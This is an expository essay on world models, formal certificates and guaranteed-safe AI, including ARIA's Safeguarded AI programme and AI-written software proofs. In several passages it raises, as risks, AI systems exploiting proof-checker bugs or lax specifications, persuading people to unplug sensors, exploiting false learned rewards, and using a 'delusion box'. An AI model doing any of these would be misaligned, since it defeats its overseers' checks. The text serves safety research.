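Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and queried them with a simpler family of either-or goals. With the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was about 0.16 for agents with 500 steps and 0.03 for agents with 10,000. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 4%. The procedure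 worked even though the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents, because each failed some goals completely.

The experiment is weak evidence about model-free learning because its agents were model-based. Each agent estimated transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, so the procedure recovered a model that the researchers had built in, though it used only the agents' choices. The recovered model was about as accurate as simple counting would have been. If 10,000 steps are spread evenly, each action is tried 100 times in each state, and counting outcomes over 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03 for a probability of 0.2.

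### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the theorem's assumptions. An agent may randomise, as long as its failure rate is below one half. An agent with a higher failure rate could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin. It would always succeed at least half as often as if it chose the better alternative, but its answers would reveal nothing about the world. The guarantee is looser for randomised agents. For an optimal agent, 50 attempts and a true probability of 0.5, the bound on the error rises from 0.07 to 0.11.

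Cifuentes's proof also needs fewer and simpler goals. In the original proof, an either-or goal with 50 attempts lists more than 10^15 sequences, one for every order in which falls and safe crossings can occur. Cifuentes uses goals with two sequences, such as one fall on the next crossing or n safe crossings in a row. If p is 10%, a run of 21 safe crossings has a probability of 10.9% and a run of 22 has 9.8%, so an optimal robot switches to the fall at n = 22. For agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

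The other extension covers agents that cannot see the full state. It holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals have no deadline and refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. A robot that moves at random will eventually complete its 20 crossings, so the only decision that matters is which light to flash, and that depends on p.

Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the true transition probabilities. For instance, the robot's tilt sensor misses half of all falls, so an owner who phrased the either-or goals in terms of sensor reports would estimate a 15% chance of a fall as 7.5%.

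Nayebi (2026) argues in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that when an agent sees only part of the state, different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on all goals up to a given depth, so competence doesn't determine the transition probabilities. This is compatible with Cifuentes's result because Nayebi's tests concern future observations, whereas Cifuentes's goals concern hidden states. Under partial observation, Nayebi proves the weaker result that a competent agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions.

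For fully observed environments, Nayebi replaces the failure rate on every goal with an average over the goals the procedure uses. The average is closer to what one can measure, but the guarantee is loose. With 100 attempts and an average regret of 4%, the bound on the average error is about 0.22, plus a smaller term.

Some agents also have to learn the dynamics while acting. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a family of environments that share their structure but differ in a hidden factor that the agent must infer from experience. Any information about the dynamics must then be in the agent's memory. If the bridge is icy on some days, an owner who questions the robot on a dry day recovers a model that is wrong for icy days.

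### Agents that are competent only in places

It is unclear how many agents are as competent as the theorem assumes. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that never randomise and choose their action from the current state and the goal alone. It proves that only an optimal agent of this kind can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit under 1 at every goal depth. One reason is that small losses multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as the best policy at each stage of a goal drops below half the best success rate after 69 stages. Querying an imperfect agent about deeper goals therefore doesn't keep improving the model's accuracy, because the agent's failure rate also rises with depth.

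Lu and colleagues respond by certifying one transition at a time. They construct goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition, and check whether the agent does well on them. If it does, its choices determine the transition's probability to within an error that shrinks as 1/n when the failure rate is small. In one comparison at depth 100, their error bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem.

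Lu and colleagues prove that where an agent does badly, one can construct a wrong model of the environment in which its choices look competent. In their experiments, the error on transitions that failed certification stayed high however deep the goals were. In a maze with 625 states, the agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch a key and open a door, both placed at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when sent to a pen and some paper at uncertified transitions. These agents, too, planned with a model they had estimated from samples.

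To certify what an agent has learned, someone has to compare its choices with the true transition probability, or with a reliable estimate from a simulator or logged data. An owner who wants to certify what the robot has learned about the bridge must already know the chance of a fall. This is hard to avoid because the agent's failure rate is measured relative to the best possible policy, whose success rate depends on the probability the owner wants to recover.

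### The good regulator theorem

The idea that good control requires a model goes back at least to the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. In its usual form, the theorem states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, makes the outcome as predictable as possible) must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby treat this policy as the model because it assigns an action to each state.

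But a policy can assign the same action to every state. A robot that always takes the road always delivers slowly, so its outcomes are perfectly predictable, and it needs no information about the bridge. Nayebi connects this problem to short horizons, because a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fails once a goal requires several coordinated steps. Savage's theorem doesn't help either, because beliefs and utilities may fit even an agent that acts purely at random.

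### Evidence from inside networks

Interpretability researchers look for world models in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an action. They typically train a second model, called a probe, to predict the state of the environment, such as the position on a game board, from these activations. Then they alter the activations and check whether the network acts as if the state had changed. Richens and colleagues cite *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), as evidence that model-free agents may even learn to plan. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network could learn to search without anyone building search into it, and such planning would be an example.

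Such work can show whether an agent uses the transition probabilities to plan. The theorem establishes only that a competent agent's policy encodes them. Probes can also find knowledge that isn't apparent from an agent's choices, for example when the agent has learned the dynamics well but plans badly.

Because researchers train the probe, it may be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or partly in both. Many probes also recover only the current state. A network can represent that the robot is on the bridge without containing any estimate of how likely the robot is to fall.

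### Using a recovered model in the specification

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model, but davidad's argument requires an explicit one. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting an explicit model from the agent. They list the guaranteed-safety framework of Dalrymple and colleagues among the proposals that need an accurate predictive model, but they expect model-free agents to become capable in environments that people cannot yet model. An extracted model would address this problem, and it would become more accurate as agents got better at long-term goals. That is also when they expect reward hacking to become important, meaning that an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend.

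This could work in the bridge example. If the robot is optimal at the goals with 100 crossings, the owner can use all values of p between 9.6% and 10.6% as a credal set. The bridge then scores at worst 10 − 60 × 0.106, or about 3.6, which still beats the road. The owner has a definite J and a proof without having studied the bridge. The owner must still supply the utilities, because the recovered probabilities don't show that a fall is bad.

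However, the owner would be checking the robot against a model that came from the robot. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 12%, but the robot has learned 10%, so it takes the bridge. The recovered model contains the same mistake, so the owner can use it to prove the policy optimal even though the road is better. Richens and colleagues observe that the procedure returns an agent's subjective model if we assume only that the agent is competent by the standards of that model.

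The owner could extract the model from a different agent, which may not share the mistake. But the owner would then need evidence that this agent is competent, which raises the problem that Lu and colleagues found with certification.

The procedure also misses rare events. With 50 attempts, an optimal robot prefers "no falls" to "at least one fall" whenever p is below about 1.4%, and the procedure estimates all such probabilities as zero. If one crossing in 100 killed a pedestrian, and the owner gave that outcome a utility of −50,000, the recovered model would leave out an expected loss of 500 per crossing. The robot would have to be optimal at goals with nearly 700,000 attempts for the procedure to distinguish a one-in-a-million accident from an impossible one.

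Repeated attempts also require that the agent can return to where it started. The theorems by Richens, Cifuentes, Nayebi, Lu and their colleagues all assume that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible events such as death, extinction or the loss of a robot in the river. If the first fall destroys the robot, it can complete 20 crossings only if it doesn't fall in the first 19. The original either-or goals then show only whether p is above or below one half. Cifuentes's goals would reveal more, because even this robot can aim for either one fall or a run of safe crossings. But the robot would have to learn the chance of a fatal fall without having had one, for example from a simulator or the records of other robots. The owner could get the probability directly from those sources.

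## What neural networks still do when the objective contains a world model

Once the owner has a world model, whether it comes from an agent's choices or from records and experiments, J is a definite function. Somebody still has to find a policy that scores high on J and prove that it does. davidad's third claim is that deep learning can still be used for this work. A neural network can be the policy. It can also estimate the policy's value function, and that estimate can become a certificate if it passes a check against the world model. A network can serve as the world model too, but then people have to work out what its internal state means.

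A mistake in J, or in the program that checks the proof, can make the result worthless. A mistake in the policy network or the certificate network does much less harm, because a bad certificate fails the check, and so does any certificate for a bad policy.

### From a guess to a lower bound

Suppose a machine earns 1 at each step while it works. After each step it breaks with probability 0.1, and a broken machine never earns again. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, so γ = 0.9. The policy is to keep the machine running. An engineer trains a network to estimate the value of a working machine, and it outputs 5, but she has no particular reason to trust that estimate.

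She can check the figure without knowing how the network arrived at it. Let r(s, π(s)) be the reward that the policy earns in state s, and let s′ be the next state. If V is a bounded function that satisfies

V(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ × E[V(s′)]

in every state of the model, then V is a lower bound on the policy's true value in every state.

To prove this, note that the inequality also holds at s′, so we can substitute it for V(s′) on the right-hand side. After n substitutions,

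V(s_0) ≤ E[r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1)] + γ^n × E[V(s_n)]

The first expectation is the policy's expected return over the first n steps, and it approaches the true value as n grows. The last term shrinks to zero because V is bounded and γ^n goes to zero. So V(s_0) cannot be higher than the true value.

For the machine, let V be 0 in the broken state, where the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. A working machine earns 1 and still works at the next step with probability 0.9, so the right-hand side is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V(working), or 1 + 0.81 × V(working). A value of 5 for V(working) satisfies the inequality, because 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. A value of 6 doesn't, because 1 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.86. The exact value solves v = 1 + 0.81v, so it is 1/0.19, or about 5.26.

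The theorem fails if V is unbounded. For example, if a robot earns nothing on an endless road and V is (1/0.9)^n at the nth milestone, each value is exactly 0.9 times the next. The inequality then holds everywhere, although every position is worth 0. An engineer can rule this out by capping the network's output.

A proposal can also fail the check when none of its values is too high. If the engineer treated odd and even steps as different states and proposed 5 for the odd ones and 0 for the even ones, both numbers would be true lower bounds. But the check would fail on an odd step, because 5 is greater than 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 1. The exact value function always passes because it makes the two sides equal. Every policy therefore has a certificate that gives its exact score, and the difficulty is finding that certificate or one close to it.

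Trained networks rarely satisfy the inequality in every state, but they can still provide a lower bound. If V exceeds the right-hand side by at most ε in every state, then V(s) − ε/(1 − γ) is a valid lower bound. The proposed value of 6 exceeds the right-hand side by 0.14, so a working machine is worth at least 6 − 0.14/0.1 = 4.6. Longer horizons make the bound looser. With γ at 0.999, the same error would lower it by 140.

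davidad's plan also requires the policy to be close to the best one, so the engineer needs an upper bound on what any policy could earn. A bounded function W provides one if W(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × E[W(s′)] for every state s and every action a. Let the machine have a gentle setting, which earns 0.5 per step and breaks it with probability 0.02. The proposal W(working) = 5.5, with 0 for the broken state, passes for both settings: normal running gives 1 + 0.81 × 5.5 = 5.455 and gentle running gives 0.5 + 0.882 × 5.5 = 5.351. No policy is therefore worth more than 5.5, and always running the machine normally is worth at least 5, so it is within 0.5 of the best. A second network could have supplied W.

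All of these checks use the transition probabilities. If the real machine breaks with probability 0.2, a working machine is worth 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57. The proof that it is worth at least 5 is still correct for the model, but it doesn't hold for the real machine, and better networks wouldn't have helped. The engineer doesn't need to know the exact breakdown rate, because V(working) = 5 passes the check for every rate up to 1/9, or about 11.1%. A parametric Markov decision process leaves such rates as unknowns, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) is about certificates for such models.

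### Las Vegas and Monte Carlo

According to davidad, AI heuristics could speed up a proof without endangering its correctness because the algorithms would be Las Vegas, not Monte Carlo. Both kinds make random choices, but a Las Vegas algorithm may take a long time and never gives a wrong answer, while a Monte Carlo algorithm finishes on schedule but may be wrong.

Simulating the machine is a Monte Carlo method. The total reward of a run lies between 0 and 10, so with about 26,500 runs the engineer can be 99% confident that her average is within 0.1 of the true value. If the average is off by more than that, she may not be able to tell from her data.

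Guessing a value function and checking it is a Las Vegas method, so a bad network that keeps proposing 6 wastes time but never produces a false theorem. The engineer can also fall back on a slow method that needs no network, starting with V = 0 and repeatedly replacing V with the right-hand side of the inequality. The bound for a working machine rises to 1, then 1.81, then 2.47, and passes 5 in the 15th round. A network that proposes 5 at once replaces those rounds with a single check. The saving is trivial for two states, but in a large model it could make the difference between getting a proof and not getting one.

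The same division lets developers use AI systems that they don't trust. davidad went on to run the Safeguarded AI research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he proposed that AI companies train their models to write code along with a proof, which a small trusted program called the kernel then checks. He thinks this feedback is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's updated plan, divides the work on neural certificates in the same way, with AI doing the hard search and a small, trusted checker verifying the result.

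Untrusted search makes flaws in the trusted components more likely to be exploited. Rewarding a capable system for finished proofs encourages it to find bugs in the kernel, false axioms, and specifications that are easier to satisfy than intended. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so her programme also funds tools that help people audit both.

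### Certificates for continuous states

The machine has two states, so two checks are enough. But a robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the engineer can't check every state one by one and needs a single argument that covers them all.

Researchers in this area often want a bound on the probability of an accident. For example, suppose a robot is three paces from the edge of a bridge, and each step takes it one pace further from the edge with probability 0.8 and one pace closer with probability 0.2. Let v be a function that is never negative, is at least 1 at the edge, and everywhere else is at least as high as its expected value after the next step. Then v is an upper bound on the probability that the robot ever reaches the edge. Xue proves a bound of this form for systems with continuous states in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*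 (2024), by the same repeated substitution as before.

One candidate is v(x) = 0.5^x, where x is the number of paces to the edge. Its expected value after a step is

0.8 × 0.5^(x+1) + 0.2 × 0.5^(x−1) = 0.8 × 0.5^x

This is less than 0.5^x at every distance, so one line of algebra covers every state and proves that the robot reaches the edge with probability at most 0.5³, or 12.5%. The candidate 0.25^x also passes, because its expected value stays the same after a step, and it lowers the bound to about 1.6%. The candidate 0.2^x would give a lower figure, but it fails because its expected value rises to 1.16 × 0.2^x after a step.

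A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value, and v is a supermartingale certificate. The probability of a fall is a value function with a reward of 1 for the first fall and no discounting. A safety certificate is therefore an upper bound on a value function, and the title of *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) refers to this connection.

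*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) sets a more demanding task. Given the system's dynamics and the distribution of random disturbances, the aim is to learn a policy that, from every starting state, reaches a target set with probability at least p and never enters an unsafe set on the way.

The certificate for this task is a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state and is at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe set. Its expected value must also fall by at least some fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target or the certificate reaches 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.95, the certificate must rise from at most 1 to at least 20 before the system can enter the unsafe set. A non-negative quantity that starts at or below 1 and never rises on average reaches 20 with probability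 at most 1/20. Its expected value also can't fall by a fixed amount forever, because it would go below zero, so with probability 1 either the system reaches the target or the certificate reaches 20. The system therefore reaches the target without entering the unsafe set with probability at least 95%.

In this approach, one network is the policy and another is the certificate. A learner trains them on sampled states, and a verifier searches for states where the conditions fail. The learner then trains on any the verifier finds, and the loop ends when the verifier proves that none remain.

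The verifier has to cover the infinitely many states between the samples. It can check that each inequality holds with a margin at every point on a grid. If the gap between the two sides of an inequality changes by at most 2 per metre, a margin of 0.01 at one point covers every state within 5 millimetres. But with 100 points per dimension, a system with two dimensions needs 10,000 checks, one with four needs 100 million, and one with ten needs 10^20. The verifier can instead use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks whether any state violates the certificate.

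Scale remains the main weakness of these methods. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports an acute need for solutions that can handle complicated models with infinitely many states and actions. It describes a method by Rickard and colleagues that replaces the solver with a statistical guarantee based on the learner's own training samples. As a result, the method also doesn't need to be given a model of the system. However, it loses the Las Vegas property, because a statistical guarantee leaves some chance that the certificate is wrong.

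### Model checking a learned policy

davidad thought that model checking was likely to be particularly feasible. For a finite model, the algorithm is simple to describe. It looks up the policy's action in each state, which leaves a system with fixed transition probabilities and no more choices to make. It then computes the probability of the property from those of the neighbouring states.

The route with 40 crossings, each of which causes a delay 10% of the time, has more than a trillion trajectories. But to find the chance of more than eight delays, a model checker only has to track how many crossings the robot has passed and how many delays it has had, which makes 861 states. Working backwards from the end of the route, the checker finds a probability of about 1.5%.

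The policy can be a neural network that takes these two numbers as input and outputs the robot's speed. The checker runs the network once in each of the 820 states that have a crossing ahead and records the speeds. After that, the calculation doesn't depend on whether the speeds came from a network.

The method also works with credal sets. If the chance of a delay at each crossing may be anywhere between 5% and 15%, the checker uses 15% for every crossing, and the calculated chance of more than eight delays rises to about 13.5%. The chance is guaranteed to be no higher than this under any model in the set.

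Model checking becomes impractical when the policy's input is rich, such as camera images, because the checker cannot run the network on every possible image. It would have to prove something about the network's behaviour on a whole group of images, such as all those in which the edge is within two paces. To define such a group, somebody must specify how scenes produce images, which adds the camera to the world model.

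An engineer can sometimes avoid analysing the network at all. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, where the proof covers the three together. On the bridge, a network could choose any move while the robot is at least six paces from the edge, provided each step is at most one pace. At five paces the monitor hands control to a backup that moves the robot away from the edge with probability 0.8, and the network resumes at six. Each time the backup takes over, the robot has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of reaching the edge, whatever the network does. The network can still cause harm by forcing many handovers, because 100 of them raise the bound on the probability of reaching the edge to about 7%. This design keeps deep learning in the main controller, but it needs a backup simple enough to verify and good enough to rescue the robot.

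### Proofs about software

Software offers much better conditions than robotics. A program's environment is mostly a processor, whose manufacturer publishes what each instruction does. The transitions are deterministic, and the state, though huge, is made of bits. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But before AI could help, the obstacle was the labour of writing proofs, which grew steeply with the size of the system.

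In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and watch for crashes. It turned these tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a separate proof-checking program, verified the proofs.

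Like a Monte Carlo method, a fuzz test can miss the inputs that matter. One of the bugs Claude found in an image decoder occurs only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Testing with small random files would never trigger it, but nobody can complete a proof about all inputs until somebody fixes the bug. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

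In davidad's argument, the program is the policy, and J is 1 if the program never crashes on any permitted input and 0 otherwise. The world model consists of a simplified Linux environment and the RISC-V instruction set, which is a published design for processors. RBC-Ukraine reports that the proofs cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs in that modelled environment, and only the properties in each specification. The proofs would not cover a fault in a physical chip or a difference between the real Linux and the modelled one.

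Google DeepMind used a similar division of labour on Signal, the protocol that encrypts messages in apps such as WhatsApp. According to a Punjabi-language report by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), researchers and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote more than six million lines of proof in the programming language Lean. The project took four weeks, and the researchers said such work usually takes expert teams years. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the copy was insecure.

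UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that the Signal proofs cover parts of the protocol, not the whole app. Earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation also sped up the analysis, and Google did not disclose the cost. The accounts of both projects come from the companies whose models were used, but outsiders can at least rerun the Signal proofs, because DeepMind is publishing them with the specifications.

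Both projects support the idea that a very large, untrusted search can produce proofs that a small program checks, but neither verified a neural network acting in an uncertain world. Six million lines are far more than people could read carefully, so confidence in the result has to rest on the checker and on the specifications that people did read.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The guaranteed-safety framework that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 extends this arrangement to AI systems that act in the physical world. Its verifier proves that a system's outputs meet a safety specification relative to a world model. The specification may limit the chance of an accident. Ammann also mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Checking these requires using the world model twice, to predict the probability of harm if the system acts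 and if it does nothing. If patients have a 4% risk of a complication without treatment and the limit is one percentage point above that, a treatment plan passes only if the model predicts a risk of 5% or less.

Many AI safety researchers, including Erik Jenner, doubt that anyone could build a good enough world model. Some sceptics argue that the model would have to predict about as well as the AI system it is meant to check, since otherwise the system could cause harm in a way that the model omits. They say an interpretable model with the abilities of an early language model would verify nothing that engineers cannot already verify by conventional means.

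Defenders reply that the model has to predict only the quantities in the specification, and only for the kinds of output the system can produce. Cryptographers prove protocols secure without predicting what people will write in their messages, and engineers prove that a bridge can withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. Proving that an AI system never tampers with a particular sensor may likewise require only a modest model. For harder cases, defenders suggest narrow but detailed models, such as a computational model of the human body that could show whether a proposed drug is poisonous.

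The sceptics reply that a quantity can depend on almost anything. Whether a sensor stays intact depends on who has access to it, and an AI system might persuade one of those people to unplug it. A model that omits persuasion can therefore support guarantees that do not hold in reality. Restricting the system's outputs, for example to a power-grid schedule in a fixed format, makes persuasion much less likely, but it also excludes general-purpose assistants, the systems that most people use. So the defenders' examples show that useful guarantees are possible for narrow systems, but not that the method extends to AI systems whose outputs are unrestricted.

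Specifications are another source of doubt. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article about AI-written proofs, that somebody must first define how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. Reviewing each specification, as the Signal team did, reduces the risk of stating a property wrongly, but it helps less with properties that nobody thought of. For example, a library proven never to crash can still give the wrong answer.

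Some critics also think the proofs are unworkable at the necessary scale. This objection has become weaker since 2024, at least for software. For continuous systems with random disturbances, AI may find better certificates, but the number of grid points a verifier must check still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme to put the framework into practice began in 2024 under davidad's direction. According to Ammann, the original aim was to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme's three strands covered mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding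 to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine British teams would work in the applications strand.

The machine-learning strand never got beyond its first phase. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the AI capabilities that the workflow needed. In November 2025, davidad said in the ARIA interview that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA cancelled the strand and moved the money to the tools.

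ARIA next said, in an update on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the applications strand would not go ahead with its planned second phase of projects on cyber-physical systems, such as power grids and supply chains. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would be far less risky than a general-purpose chat service. But AI had advanced so quickly that ARIA rejected its earlier assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. A verified gatekeeper does not protect anyone from a model that other people run without one. Ammann also writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

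In 2026 Ammann took over as director, davidad became a technical adviser, and cybersecurity became the main application. By December 2026, ARIA had chosen eight projects, with £22 million between them, to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's continuing call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. These attacks are valuable because they can expose threats that the specifications left out.

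So far the programme has delivered mostly theory and early models. The theory teams were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of their projects as closed in September 2026, while work on supermartingale certificates and on certifying AI agents was still under way. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes involved. In December ARIA said it was still building and testing its toolkit.

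The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature, and the remaining first-phase projects in that area will run to completion. But the eight new projects can take most of their world models from the published rules of processors and programming languages. They will test how well AI can search for proofs but provide much less evidence about whether anyone can write an adequate model of a power grid or a hospital.

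## Stating what matters inside a learned world model

Nobody has a complete set of equations for a hospital or a busy street, so a world model of either would probably have to be learned. An engineer can train a neural network on recordings to predict what follows each action. Once she fixes the weights, the rounding rules, the distribution of the random draws and the starting situations, the network is a definite mathematical function, and so is any J computed from it. We may still be unable to tell what a high value of J means, because the network's internal states are lists of numbers that nobody chose.

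Suppose one network represents the delivery robot by two numbers, its height above the river and its speed, and a second network stores their sum and difference. If the height is 2 and the speed is 1, the first network holds (2, 1) and the second holds (3, 1). The second network can recover the height and speed, do the same calculation as the first and convert the results back into a sum and difference, so both make exactly the same predictions. Let J assign −50 to every state whose first number is below 0.5. J is formal for either network, but it penalises low heights only in the first. To penalise the same heights in the second, J would have to assign −50 when the two numbers add up to less than 1. Training on predictions doesn't favour either network, and real networks can mix thousands of numbers in much more complicated ways.

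### Formal, explicit, interpretable and accurate

A world model is formal if it is a definite function, and explicit if somebody has written it into the specification of the objective. It is interpretable if people know what its states stand for, and accurate if its predictions match reality. (Usage varies. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls a model explicit if it learns dynamics that an agent can roll forward to plan, whether or not any objective mentions it.)

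A model can have any one of these properties without the other three. A network with random weights is formal, but no objective refers to it, its states mean nothing and it predicts badly. An objective could include a table of transition frequencies with unlabelled columns, missing entries and mistakes. That model is explicit, but the missing entries leave some policies without a score. "Robots only fall when it rains hard" is easy to understand, but it is false and too vague to calculate with, and no objective includes it. A driver who has used the bridge for twenty years may predict falls very well without being able to explain how.

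A well-trained network inside J is formal, explicit and perhaps accurate, and that is enough for a proof about J. But to choose J, the owner also has to know which of the network's states represent falls.

The network's state may not contain the information an objective needs. Zhu points out that a latent representation, the compressed state that a network computes from its observations, need not correspond one-to-one to the true state. An encoder that turned every observation into the same list of numbers would make the next list perfectly predictable but would be useless for deciding anything. In a less extreme case, the camera never shows the ground behind the fence, and a parcel that lands there never affects a later frame. Keeping track of that parcel would not improve frame predictions, so a network trained only to predict frames may not do it. If it doesn't, no function of its state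 can penalise the robot for throwing parcels over the fence.

### Where the reward comes from in imagined training

Developers already train policies inside learned models. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent for Minecraft, a video game in which players dig for materials and make tools. Dreamer 4 trained on 2,541 hours of recorded play without interacting with the game. One network compresses each video frame into a list of numbers. Another predicts the next list from the earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.

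The reward comes from event labels in the recordings. The researchers used them to mark when a player completed one of 20 tasks, and trained a small network to predict these marks from the model's internal state. They then trained the policy on sequences the model generated, using this network to score them. The agent obtained a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games, which no agent had previously done from recordings alone. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes on average to obtain one.

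The real game records exactly whether the player holds a diamond, but the learned model has no variable designed to do this. Hafner and colleagues report that items in the imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. If an imagined lump of coal turns into a diamond, the reward network may give a reward for it, and the model has no separate record for checking whether the imagined player really has a diamond.

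Newer robotics systems get their rewards in similar ways. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a classifier judges from the encoded state whether the robot has completed its task. An imagined run ends once the classifier is more than 90% confident, so the policy collects no further reward. The researchers trained no reward model for a second, less accurate world model because they did not trust that world model enough to optimise a policy inside it. World-VLA-Loop, one of the systems in the overview *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), predicts a success-or-failure reward along with the future frames. Developers can also use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge the imagined result.

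Labels alone do not determine what a learned reward refers to. Suppose people label 10,000 clips of deliveries, and in every clip the parcel is on the doorstep exactly when the camera shows it there. "The parcel is on the doorstep" and "the camera shows a parcel on the doorstep" then fit the labels equally well, and more clips of the same kind won't distinguish them. A policy that maximises the predicted reward might find a case where they differ, such as a photograph of a parcel in front of the lens.

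Simpler mistakes can also ruin training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which a policy learned only from the rewards of a vision-language model that had seen no examples of the task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task because the model kept judging it complete too early. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that false images in imagined sequences can produce false rewards, which the policy learns to exploit. It therefore penalises the stretches that look most hallucinated.

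In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) treat the reward model as a source of error separate from the dynamics. They show that averaging over more imagined runs reduces the effect of random noise in the reward but does not remove a systematic bias. They measure the reward model's error as the largest difference between the learned and the true reward for the same state and action. This assumes that the real and learned environments have the same states. If the learned state is a list of unlabelled numbers, the error is undefined until somebody specifies which real situation that state represents.

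### Translating a goal into a new model

Davidad calls this task ontology identification. A model's ontology is the set of things and states it distinguishes. The problem predates the networks in which it now arises.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to a model that the agent later replaces. An agent schooled in classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal is no longer defined either. De Blanc's solution is a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. He chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction,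 so that each model can imitate the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map that his program found matches each new end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle location about equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and the other locations get 0, as one would hope.

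Other goals translate less clearly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand at the third of the four locations. The same map gives a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five locations and about 0.5 to the middle one, so the goal has become "stand next to the right end". The owner may have meant "stand third from the left", and we can't tell which was intended from the structure of the two models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large models. It also starts from an old model that people understand, so for a network trained from scratch, somebody would have to write one by hand.

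In Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent first learns a model and then calculates utility from the model's hidden state. Hibbard was responding to Ring and Orseau, who argued that an agent rewarded for what it observes will use a "delusion box", a device that lets it overwrite its own observations.

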